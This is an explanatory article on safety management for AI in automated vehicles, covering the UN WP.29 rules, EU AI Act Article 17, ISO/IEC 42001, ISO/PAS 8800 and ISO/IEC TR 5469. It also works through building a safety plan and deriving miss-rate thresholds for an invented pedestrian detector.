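ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reports that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two sets of rules on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement. Their technical requirements are largely the same, but their legal effects differ.

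Both cover systems that perform the entire driving task within defined operating conditions. These include driverless taxis and cars that drive themselves on a motorway but may ask a person to take over. The rules exclude driver assistance, so they don't apply to the emergency braking system with its pedestrian detector, but they do apply to a driverless taxi that uses the same detector.

The rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed pass/fail tests, according to WP.29's record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Regulators also examine the organisation that does the testing, because there is no complete specification to test against.

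The SMS must cover development, production, deployment and the period afterwards, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. It must include processes for monitoring vehicles in service and reporting safety-relevant events to the authorities. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) adds that the obligations extend to suppliers, software developers and service providers.

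Draft UN guidance gives the most detail on the safety policy. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the policy has to cover:

- principles and objectives
- recognition of the risks of automated driving throughout the life cycle
- the organisation's structure and safety governance
- evidence of commitment to safety
- ways of engaging staff in the culture of safety

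The manufacturer has to arrange periodic independent audits of the system, both internal and external. Under Regulation No. 185, the national approval authority, or a technical service it designates, also verifies the safety policy and reviews the safety case. Under the Global Technical Regulation, whether a designated assessor reviews the safety case depends on the country, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). These audits may vary in strictness, and in October 2026 the European Commission proposed harmonising them.

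The rules depend on the assumption that the driving software doesn't change its behaviour by learning in the vehicle as it drives. Every change to the model then has to pass through the manufacturer's processes, so an auditor who examines those processes can learn something about future versions.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) officially notified the parties on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will enter into force six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object before then. This is later than UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which expected the new framework to take effect in about a month. The accompanying guidance may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

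Regulators are still working out how to handle AI within this framework. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system alongside the SMS, with processes for data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to reapprove each updated model. This would make frequent improvements easier but give authorities less direct oversight of the model that drives the vehicle. Japan raised a related concern that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident when a single AI model performs the whole driving task. A WP.29 group on AI is drafting a reference document whose outline, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, treats data as a safety-relevant engineering artefact.

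### Type approval and self-certification

Regulation No. 185 is written for countries with type approval, such as the EU's member states, Japan and South Korea, where an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. Other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the process in each one.

In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without advance approval from an authority, although regulators can investigate and order a recall later. The Global Technical Regulation exists largely for such countries, and it does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each party is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text, and must notify WP.29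 in writing if it concludes that it can't.

Countries differ in how they plan to use the UN text. Transport Canada's *United Nations Global Technical Regulation automated driving systems* states that Canada must develop regulations that include all or part of it. China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft but with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on the SMS, and plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027.

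The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the Global Technical Regulation but opposed turning its management requirements directly into US vehicle standards. It argued that regulating a company's internal processes doesn't establish a minimum level of safety performance, because the result depends on the people involved and their judgement. It also argued that outside reviewers only add their own judgements.

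The argument is right that an SMS can't show that a product is safe. A company can follow every process and still build a detector that misses too many people at dusk. But fixed performance tests aren't enough either, because a manufacturer can train a system to pass them without making it safe on other roads. The UN rules address both problems by requiring an SMS and a safety case for the product. That seems the better arrangement, provided the authorities have enough expertise to challenge the safety case.

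### Article 17 of the EU AI Act and EN 18286

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the same problem through quality management. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a documented quality management system. It lists 13 elements, which fall into a few groups:

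- a strategy for complying with the law, including how the provider will manage changes to the system
- procedures for design, development, quality control and testing, and the technical standards the provider will apply
- procedures for data, from collection and labelling to storage and retention
- risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents
- communication with authorities, record keeping and resources, including security of supply
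- an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff

Article 17 differs most clearly from ISO 26262-2 in its detailed attention to data, but it doesn't explicitly require a safety culture or a safety function independent of the delivery schedule. A provider may scale its quality management system to the size of its organisation, but must still achieve the level of protection the Act requires.

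EN 18286:2026 turns the article into requirements that a company can implement and an auditor can check. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC developed this voluntary standard for the AI Act. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 covers only the quality management system, so the provider needs other evidence that its product is accurate and robust.

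For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, the provider itself verifies that its quality management system complies. In some biometric cases, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the quality management system, and product law may require outside assessment for products such as medical devices.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. ERTICO lists an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, as in force. The European Commission's proposal for that law set the latest dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Companies have more time than they expected, but they need a management system before they have a product, and building one can take a year or more.

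Article 17 doesn't apply directly to the AI in a car. Vehicles are covered by their own type-approval law. When the Commission writes new rules under that law, it must take the Act's product requirements into account, but these don't include Article 17. A carmaker selling a driverless taxi in Europe should therefore look to the vehicle rules for its management duties. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 17 does apply to medical device makers, but they can include its elements in the quality system that medical device law already requires.

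### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems that any organisation developing, providing or using AI can apply. It is structured like ISO's standards for quality and information security. Under the standard, top management sets an AI policy, and the organisation assesses risks and possible impacts on people and society, then carries out internal audits and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, the AI life cycle and suppliers. Certification bodies can audit an organisation against the standard and certify it.

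A certificate is evidence that an organisation has a functioning management system, but not that its product is safe. Auditors examine processes and samples of records without testing the pedestrian detector. The organisation chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so it may leave out the detector team. It also selects which controls apply, giving a reason for each exclusion, and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

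Suppose one carmaker accepts a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 under certain conditions, and another accepts one that misses 1 in 100. Both might obtain the certificate if they assessed the risk, recorded the decision and followed their own procedures. A buyer could not tell from the certificates alone which detector misses fewer pedestrians.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, so it covers threats to the organisation's own objectives, such as a damaged reputation or a failed investment, as well as harm to people. Article 17 of the EU AI Act is tied more closely to the product, because the Act also sets requirements for the high-risk system itself. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 therefore can't replace conformity with Article 17, although a certified company will probably already have many of the necessary records, roles and data procedures.

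China has also added a standard in this area, YD/T 7173-2026, which took effect on 1 November 2026. The YD/T prefix marks it as a recommended standard for the communications industry, so companies have to follow it only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

### The elements compared

| Element | ISO 26262-2 | UN rules | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and risk criteria | Company rules for functional safety; integrity levels set the rigour | Safety policy; no unreasonable risk, and at least the level of a competent and careful driver | Compliance strategy; the provider must judge the residual risk acceptable | AI policy; the company sets its own risk criteria |
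| Responsibility at the top | Authority and resources for people with safety duties | Organisational structure and safety governance | Accountability framework for management and staff | Duties for top management |
| Independence | Four levels for people who check work products | Independent internal and external audits | Notified body in some cases; no independent safety function in Article 17 | Impartial auditors |
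| Authority to stop | Formal release decision for each product | Under Regulation No. 185, no sale without approval | Provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant system | Control on meeting requirements before deployment |
| Competence | Required, for functional safety | Qualifications and experience for safety decisions, in draft guidance | Resource management, with no list of skills | Required, for work that affects AI performance |
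| Suppliers | Covered in Part 8 of ISO 26262 | Duties extend through the supply chain | Security of supply; written agreements with suppliers of AI components | Supplier controls |
| Escalation and incidents | Process for resolving safety anomalies | Monitoring, and reports to authorities | Procedures for reporting serious incidents | Controls for raising concerns and communicating incidents |
| Internal audit | Functional safety audit for projects at higher integrity levels | Periodic | Quality control and assurance; Article 17 names no internal audit | Required at planned intervals |
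| Safety culture | Required, with examples of good and bad signs | Policy must describe how the company engages staff | Not an element of Article 17 | Staff awareness of the AI policy; no safety culture requirement |

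## What goes into the safety plan for one AI project?

Before a safety manager can list a project's safety activities, someone has to decide whether the AI can contribute to harm and how far existing standards cover the technology. These decisions determine what goes into the safety plan and how much of it the team has to work out for itself.

### Deciding whether the AI is safety-related

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to any AI that might foreseeably receive a safety requirement, either because it performs the function itself or because it acts as a safety mechanism for something else. It covers only series production vehicles and excludes systems unique to special vehicles, such as those designed for drivers with disabilities.

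Components rated QM are the doubtful cases. QM stands for quality management and is the rating below ASIL A. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a component with this rating needs no safety management, so a safety manager might leave it out of the plan. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, consider this a mistake when the component contains AI. They work for the chipmaker Qualcomm and have published a decision flow for applying ISO/PAS 8800. Their reasoning comes down to three questions:

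1. Does the component contain an AI model?
2. Does the hazard analysis under ISO 26262, or the separate one under ISO 21448, find that the component can contribute to harm? A QM rating in the first analysis doesn't settle the second.
3. Can engineers link the risk to the model's behaviour or performance?

If all three answers are yes, the project applies ISO/PAS 8800 in addition to the other two standards.

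Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a driver assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component judges whether the car is on a motorway. If the car is on an ordinary road near one, the component may get this wrong and the car may offer the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Abbaspour and colleagues rated the possible injuries as severe, the situation as normally controllable and its probability as low. Under ISO 26262, this combination is rated QM (quality management). Under ISO 21448, engineers still have to assess the remaining risk despite the low probability, because the severity and controllability ratings are both above zero.

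The hazard would have been rated ASIL A under the same table if the situation had been one class more common. The QM rating therefore reflects how rarely the situation occurs much more than how bad it would be. The Qualcomm engineers also gave the driver's responsibility for activating the feature safely as a reason, but this reason is weak when the car has just offered the feature. They only assumed that the remaining risk was too high, so the example shows why the second analysis is necessary but not that this feature is dangerous.

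Older advice was less strict. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), from the Japanese research project SEAMS, describes adding a safety monitor so that engineers can treat the learned component as QM. By the Qualcomm engineers' reasoning, the component would still belong in the plan if it could cause harm without any fault, as the pedestrian detector clearly could.

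### Usage levels and technology classes

The next step is to classify the AI. ISO and IEC published a scheme for this in January 2024 in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which applies to all industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the full text. One of the scheme's two axes, the usage level, describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function.

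| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration (not from the report) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, and can make decisions automatically | The pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but makes no automated decisions | A model that diagnoses a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A coding model that writes part of the braking software |
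| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automated decisions | A coding model that writes part of the lens diagnosis |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that avoids crowded streets, so the car has to brake for people less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because engineers have separated the two | A voice assistant on its own processor |

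The technology class describes how well engineers can develop and review the AI with existing functional safety standards. In Class I, those standards are sufficient. In Class II, they cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

One component can contain elements of different classes. The programming libraries that carry out a neural network's calculations may be Class I, because engineers can review them like other software. The trained network that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III. A simple model may be entirely Class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training.

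No measurement separates Class II from Class III, so a team that puts its pedestrian detector in Class II is claiming to know enough additional methods to make up for the missing specification. An independent reviewer should examine that claim before approving the plan.

The usage level can also be debatable. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that helps operators understand where leaking hydrogen is spreading. The designers chose level D because an independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic performs the safety function. This is right as long as the shutdown works regardless of what the operators do. But if the model's predictions lead operators to act earlier or later, this changes how often the shutdown has to intervene, and the technical report gives that kind of effect as an example of level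 C. The choice matters because the report allows a model to keep learning during operation only at level D.

### How the class changes the plan

For a Class I component, or any component at level D, the safety manager can largely reuse a conventional plan. At level D, the plan also needs an activity to show that the separation works, including when the AI overloads a shared processor or sends nonsensical data to neighbouring components.

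Class II requires the most new planning. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from it (which includes training), and producing outputs. For each stage, the team selects desirable properties, such as robustness, identifies the questions each property raises, chooses methods for answering them, and sets criteria for accepting the results. Egawa and Mariani's (2022) presentation on the draft, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, gives examples of these questions. For verifiability, the team has to decide how it will know that verification is complete, and for performance, whether to count errors by pixel, image, sequence or dataset.

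For the pedestrian detector, the choice between images and sequences affects the whole plan. Missing a person in one image may be harmless if the detector finds the same person a tenth of a second later, but ten misses in a row are dangerous, and an average over single images hides them. Before ordering the data, the team has to know that it needs video with each pedestrian labelled from start to finish.

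In Class III the plan has to change the design, because no set of tests will be enough. Egawa and Mariani describe three patterns:

- A conventional back-up function takes over when a detection mechanism finds the AI's output unsafe.
- A supervisor restricts the AI to actions that engineers have determined to be safe.
- Several AI components vote, if neither a back-up nor safe limits exist.

Voting helps only if the components fail on different inputs. To achieve this, Egawa and Mariani suggest using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors, among other measures. A plan that calls for two networks should therefore include a check of how independent they are. For example, *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an invented lane-detection project in which two networks turn out to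 have similar architectures and the same training data. The second set of labels, supposedly independent, was probably made by shifting the first by a constant distance.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not explicitly use the classes and usage levels. ISO relates its guidance to levels A1, A2 and C, and suggests using the levels to help find requirements. A car project can follow ISO/PAS 8800 without classifying its detector, but classification takes little time and requires the team to state early whether it knows how to verify what it plans to build.

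### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

A technical report contains information but no requirements. ISO and IEC are replacing this one with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The project began as a single document, which the committees split in May 2024. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series.

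The voting and comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. At that stage the committee still has to resolve the comments and approve a final text. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project on 6 May 2024. DIN's German project notice, *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as a companion to the applicable functional safety standards, so a factory robot project would use it alongside IEC 61508. A safety manager who uses the 2024 classes now should record the reasons for each choice, since Part 1 may attach requirements to them later.

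### Clause 7 of ISO/PAS 8800 and what came before it

Clause 7, on AI safety management, is the part of ISO/PAS 8800 closest to a safety plan. It is about seven pages long, compared with 16 for the clause on data. ISO's free preview lists the clause's contents as objectives, prerequisites, general requirements, a reference AI safety lifecycle, iterative ways of developing AI systems, and work products. ISO sells the detailed wording, but several engineers have described the lifecycle publicly.

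As Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it, the lifecycle starts with the assurance argument and the AI safety requirements. Data management and model development follow, then verification and validation, and finally monitoring in operation. The team repeats these steps as necessary. Because the team outlines its safety case first, it can plan activities to produce the evidence it lacks. The Qualcomm engineers also stress that each AI safety requirement and its dataset requirements should be linked in both directions, and that a modified AI system should be approved again before it goes back into operation.

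Skoglund and colleagues connect this lifecycle to the conventional one on the left side of the V, where engineers allocate safety requirements to the AI system. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds defining the AI component's boundaries and interfaces, and checking data quality and coverage. It also includes hazards specific to AI behaviour, although ISO leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level. A plan can satisfy both descriptions if the vehicle team owns the hazard analysis and the AI team must report every new weakness to the vehicle team.

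Before ISO wrote a separate document, Radlak and colleagues, most of them at the certification company exida, went through the phases of ISO 26262 and added machine-learning content to each affected work product. The software requirements specification, for instance, would also contain the dataset specification and the labelling policy, and the software unit design would contain the training settings. Radlak and colleagues thought a new standard would take too long to agree on and might contradict existing ones.

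Radlak and colleagues proposed bringing in machine-learning engineers at the concept phase. Earlier proposals had put machine learning in the software phase, but by then other engineers have chosen the sensors and processors. If the safety concept requires two different networks and the car has only one suitable processor, the team can't carry it out. Radlak and colleagues never tested their proposal on a complete project, which would have meant collecting a dataset from written requirements and validating the result on the road.

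ISO eventually chose the separate document, though much of it tailors ISO 26262 as they had proposed. Others have continued to add to existing processes. *AI-FSM* (2024), from the EU-funded SAFEXPLAIN project, is an annex for companies to use with their conventional functional safety management. A white paper by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS (2025) combines several standards in one lifecycle and applies it to an AI-based motor controller.

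### Scope, operating conditions and assumptions

The plan starts by describing the AI system, its boundaries and the conditions in which it has to work. For the pedestrian detector, the boundary might run from the camera image to the list of detected people. The operating conditions include speed, road type, light, weather and the kinds of people the car may meet.

The data has to include conditions outside those the system is meant for, because a system built only on images from permitted conditions may not be able to tell when it has left them. The lane-keeping system in Radlak and colleagues' example is meant only for dry motorways in daylight. In the invented test results, it fails to recognise rain and lets the driver switch it on. The dataset has no images of motorways in winter, and the monitor can't identify winter conditions.

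The detector's team also depends on things other people control, and the plan has to list these as assumptions about the encompassing system. The team may assume that the camera sits at a certain height, that the braking software compares several images before it acts, that a radar confirms obstacles, and that an attentive driver has their hands on the wheel. Each assumption needs an owner outside the team who confirms it and reports any change. If the carmaker later uses the same detector for hands-free driving, the assumption about the driver no longer holds and the hazard ratings based on it may be wrong. The detector's developers might never hear about the new use, because the detector will not have changed.

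### Roles, work products and tailoring

The plan should name the person who owns each activity and the person who accepts its work product. If it names only a department, nobody there can tell who has to act when an activity is late. The plan also records how independent each reviewer has to be.

Tailoring is the part of an AI plan that reviewers should read most carefully. Every project with a neural network will omit or replace some activities of ISO 26262. A recorded reason such as "not applicable to neural networks" is too weak, because it explains why the team dropped an activity but not what will now find the mistakes that the activity used to find. A better entry for structural coverage would be:

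- **Activity changed:** measuring which parts of the network's code the tests have run.
- **Purpose of the original:** finding untested code and functions that nobody asked for.
- **Reason for the change:** a few images run nearly all the code.
- **Replacement:** coverage of combinations of light, weather, distance and type of pedestrian, plus conventional coverage for the ordinary code around the network.
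- **What remains uncovered:** behaviour that depends on features nobody thought to list.

The last line describes a weakness that the safety case needs to address. Tailoring can also add activities, such as the dataset safety analysis in ISO/PAS 8800.

### Suppliers, bought datasets and pretrained models

Carmakers and suppliers divide their work in what Part 8 of ISO 26262 calls a development interface agreement. It records who carries out each safety activity, which work products the parties exchange, and whom to contact on each side. For a learned component, it should also state who decides whether a miss is a safety problem, who pays for new data if the requirements change, and how quickly the supplier must deliver a corrected model. If the agreement omits the last two points, the parties may spend weeks negotiating while cars with a known weakness are on the road.

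A purchased dataset needs an acceptance check like any other purchased part. The buyer compares it with the dataset requirements and has other people relabel a sample. In an example by Radlak and colleagues, two people label every image, a third labels a random 10%, and other suppliers check 20% of the data. Radlak and colleagues call these percentages arbitrary and want each project to calculate its own from the statistical significance it needs. The buyer should also ask how the seller produced the labels. If a model drew the bounding boxes and people only corrected them, they may all have missed the same pedestrians the model missed.

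Pretrained models are harder to check. Many teams start with a network that another company has trained on a large, general collection of images, then train it further on their own. The team needs less data this way, but it inherits weaknesses it can't trace to any requirement. The original collection may also contain some of the team's test images, especially if these are public, which would make the test results look better than they should. The plan can reduce both problems by requiring newly recorded test images and freezing the exact version of the pretrained model. If the supplier can't describe its training data, the team has to list this as a limitation in the safety case.

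### Confidence in tools

ISO 26262 has a method for deciding how far to trust a development tool. Engineers ask whether an error in the tool could introduce a mistake into the product or hide one, and how likely they are to notice the error. Their answers determine the tool's confidence level, from TCL1 to TCL3. A tool at TCL1 needs no further work. A tool at TCL2 or TCL3 needs qualification, which means evidence that it is reliable enough for the product's integrity level.

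Radlak and colleagues expected several machine-learning tools to be rated TCL2 or TCL3, because people have few ways of noticing a subtle training error. Such complex software is difficult to qualify. The project in their example avoids qualification by training models in two frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and testing the results extensively, which they consider enough for TCL1.

Two different frameworks can still share an error, because both may use the same library of calculations on the same make of processor. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text lists frameworks, compilers, libraries and hardware as separate elements and includes all of them in the safety considerations. A plan should do the same, add the labelling program, and name a version for each.

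### Review points and going back a step

In an AI project, reviews are most useful just before the team does something expensive or irreversible, whereas a plan for conventional software usually places them at the end of each phase. For the detector, this means holding reviews before ordering most of the data, choosing the camera and processor, using the final test images for the first time, and releasing the system.

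Machine-learning teams constantly go back to earlier steps. The plan needs criteria for when retraining is no longer the right response, but not a formal procedure for every training run. For example, the team could be free to retrain on its development data but have to reopen the dataset requirements if performance on one group of pedestrians stays below its threshold after three attempts (an illustrative number). If more data doesn't help either, the team would have to reconsider the camera, the operating conditions or the vehicle's safety concept. Without such a rule, the developers will probably keep retraining, because it is the step they control.

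The criteria also have to cover problems that appear late. Radlak and colleagues point out that validating the whole system may reveal incomplete dataset requirements even after the model has passed its software tests. The plan should therefore name the step the team returns to and the person who makes that decision.

### A worked plan for the pedestrian detector

The plan below is an invented example for the emergency braking system. A real project would have to derive its own numbers.

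| Activity | Owner | Input | Output | Completion criterion | Event that reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define scope and classify the AI | Safety manager | Vehicle concept, hazard analysis | Scope statement, level A1 and Class II with reasons, assumptions | Vehicle team has confirmed every assumption in writing | Another function starts to use the detector |
| Divide work with suppliers | Supplier manager | Scope statement, draft requirements | Signed agreements for camera, labelling and pretrained model | Every work product has one owner | A supplier changes its data, model or subcontractor |
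| Derive AI safety requirements | AI safety engineer | Vehicle safety requirements, operating conditions | Requirements with metrics and provisional thresholds | Every vehicle requirement leads to a measurable AI requirement | Hazard analysis changes, or a pilot misses a threshold |
| Specify and collect data | Dataset owner | AI safety requirements | Dataset requirements, training data, separate test data | 500 different wheelchair users (illustrative); under 1% label errors in a relabelled sample (illustrative) | Somebody finds a missing group or condition |
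| Evaluate tools | Tool engineer | Tools, libraries and versions | Tool evaluation report | Every harmful tool error has a check, or the tool is qualified | A new version of any tool or library |
| Train and select the model | Model owner | Training data, evaluated tools | Frozen model, development log | Meets thresholds on development data in 3 training runs out of 3 (illustrative) | Training data changes, or verification fails |
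| Verify the model | Test lead from another team | Frozen model, unused test data | Results by group and condition | Misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 within 40 metres, and 1 in 500 in any group (illustrative) | Any change to the parameters |
| Analyse remaining weaknesses | AI safety engineer | Verification results | List of known insufficiencies and measures | Vehicle team has accepted or reduced the risk from each | A new kind of miss |
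| Integrate and validate in the car | Vehicle test lead | Frozen model, braking software, known insufficiencies | Validation report | At most 1 unnecessary hard braking in 100,000 km (illustrative) | A change to camera, detector or brakes |
| Prepare monitoring and updates | Operations manager | Assumptions, known insufficiencies | Monitoring instructions, change plan | A test report from one car has reached the detector team | A new law, sensor or market |
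| Complete the safety case | Safety manager | All outputs above | Safety case, release request | Independent reviewer has closed every open point | Any other activity reopens |

Suppose a pilot shows that the detector misses seated people at 40 metres because they cover too few pixels. The safety manager reopens the AI safety requirements and asks the vehicle team whether the car needs to detect them at that distance. If it does, the team also reopens the camera supplier agreement and postpones the data order, because images from the old camera may be of little use. The order would have gone ahead if the plan had listed activities and their dates but not the events that reopen them.

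### When nobody knows the thresholds yet

The completion criteria are the hardest part of this table to fill in. When the team writes the plan, it usually doesn't know what miss rate the detector can reach, how many images that will take, or what miss rate the car can tolerate. The answers depend on each other, because a stricter limit on misses takes more test data to confirm.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper found that this has not been done for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over.

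The example by Abbaspour and colleagues shows how difficult the breakdown is. Their illustrative target for the car is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. Their motorway detector may make one false classification in ten hours, or one per 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. The car can then meet its target only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event, which depends on drivers, roads and the rest of the car. They also require at least 99% of classifications to be correct. If the detector makes five classifications a second, as a related requirement suggests, this allows 1,800 errors in ten hours instead of one. They offer their values only as a proof of concept, but similar conflicts could easily remain in a real plan if nobody records where each number came from.

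A project can respond by fixing all thresholds in advance. This best prevents a team from adjusting the standard to its results, and it lets suppliers quote a price. But the thresholds may be guesses. If one is too lenient, the team may stop improving the detector once the detector passes. If one is impossible to reach, managers will probably grant exceptions, and people will learn that thresholds are negotiable. A wrong guess may also lead the team to spend its data budget on the wrong scenes.

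Staged plans leave some thresholds open until a decision point, such as the end of a pilot with a small dataset. By then the team knows more about what is achievable and can still change the camera or narrow the operating conditions. The main risk is that the team will simply set the threshold at whatever the pilot achieved, because the company has already spent money and perhaps promised a launch date. A staged plan should therefore state in advance which results would stop the project or change the design.

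Revisable plans can change at any time, provided that the team records each change and the reason for it. This suits the way machine-learning teams work. Under the technical report, teams are also expected to identify and confirm acceptance criteria during development. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a version in which requirements only get stricter. If tests show too much risk for the car, engineers might raise the confidence the detector needs from 0.80 to 0.85. In practice, teams are often under pressure to relax requirements instead. Ten small relaxations, each with a sensible reason, can add up to a risk that nobody would have approved at the start, and a record of the changes doesn't prevent this unless someone reads it as a whole.

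The three approaches work best at different levels. Management can fix the acceptable risk for the car before the project starts, because that risk doesn't depend on what the detector can do. The team can set the detector's thresholds after a pilot and revise them later, as long as together they still meet the vehicle-level limit. Tightening a threshold might need only the safety manager's approval, while relaxing one should need approval from someone outside the project and a new calculation of the vehicle-level risk. If the team revises a threshold based on test results, it also needs new test images, because the old ones influenced the threshold they would be checking.

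## Which safety activities come at each stage, from concept to testing?

The reference lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 begins when the vehicle team gives the AI team a safety requirement. The AI team translates it into numerical targets, chooses a design, builds datasets, trains a model and tests it. The vehicle team then checks the result in the car. Engineers write the safety case throughout this process, using evidence from each step.

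The inputs and outputs below come from Hawkins's stop-sign example for BSI, in condensed form. The last column gives typical reasons for going back.

| Step | Purpose | Input | Output | What sends the team back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the requirement | Establish what the car needs from the AI | Vehicle hazard analysis, system design | Allocated safety requirements, input space | An assumption about the car is wrong |
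| Refine it | Make it measurable | Allocated requirements, input space | AI safety requirements | A number can't be traced to a need of the car |
| Choose model and architecture | Find a design that can meet the numbers | AI safety requirements, target processor | Architecture, with reasons | No design meets the numbers on that processor |
| Build datasets | Give the model the right examples | AI safety requirements, camera details | Dataset requirements, datasets, dataset safety analysis | A group or condition is missing |
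| Train | Produce a suitable model | Training and validation data | Model, development log | No candidate reaches the thresholds |
| Verify the component | Test it on unseen data | Frozen model, separate test data | Verification report | A threshold fails in any condition |
| Integrate and validate | Check the whole car | Verified model, other components | Validation report | The car misses its requirement although the model passed |
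| Analyse safety | Find causes of errors and choose measures | Designs, data, failed tests | Known insufficiencies, new requirements | The cause lies in an earlier step |

Safety analysis has its own clause near the end of the document, but the work runs through all the other steps.

### From "do not hit pedestrians" to a miss rate

"Do not hit pedestrians" is too general to train or test a detector against, so developers have to turn such goals into measurable requirements. For stop signs, Hawkins starts with the acceptable number of missed signs in 1,000 miles of driving. Dividing this by the number of signs the car is likely to meet over that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the system architect decides how many of those frames need a correct detection. The car's top speed and worst braking performance determine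 how far away detection has to begin. The result is the requirement for correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A further requirement limits the position error to 1.2 metres.

The requirement on false alarms shows why somebody has to review the wording. When a frame contains no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the component should report no sign in more than 99% of such frames, but read literally, the requirement could allow a false alarm in 98% of them.

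Pedestrian detection has a public example too. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a simulator and is meant for country roads. Radar reports objects ahead, and a neural network judges from the camera image whether they are pedestrians. Its requirements apply when the radar estimates less than four seconds to a collision:

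- The network identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.
- It misses at most 7% of them within 50 metres.
- It reports false pedestrians in at most 0.1% of images.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses no pedestrian in more than one image.
- It places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.

These limits are not fully consistent. If the network misses a pedestrian in 7% of images, independently each time, it will miss that pedestrian at least twice in about 4% of five-image sequences. The sequence requirement allows only 1%, which would require a miss rate of about 3% per image. In practice the errors are not independent, because a dark coat in front of a dark hedge is just as hard to see a tenth of a second later. A team therefore has to test sequences directly rather than calculate the result from single images.

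The same reasoning applies to the invented pedestrian detector, whose safety plan allows it to miss at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 within 40 metres, and at most 1 in 500 in any group. The 40 metres can be worked out from the braking function. The car brakes 1.6 seconds before a collision, and at 60 km/h it travels 27 metres in that time. If the braking software accepts a pedestrian only after the detector has found them in four of five consecutive images, at ten images a second this adds half a second, in which the car travels another 8 metres. A small margin brings the total to 40 metres.

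The requirement must also cover lighting, because good results in daylight could hide poor ones at dusk. The refined requirement applies the limit of 1 in 500 separately to daylight, dusk and unlit roads at night. At dusk, under the four-out-of-five rule, this limit would correspond to a miss rate of about 1.4% per image if errors were independent. These numbers are illustrative, but the vehicle team can check the reason for each one.

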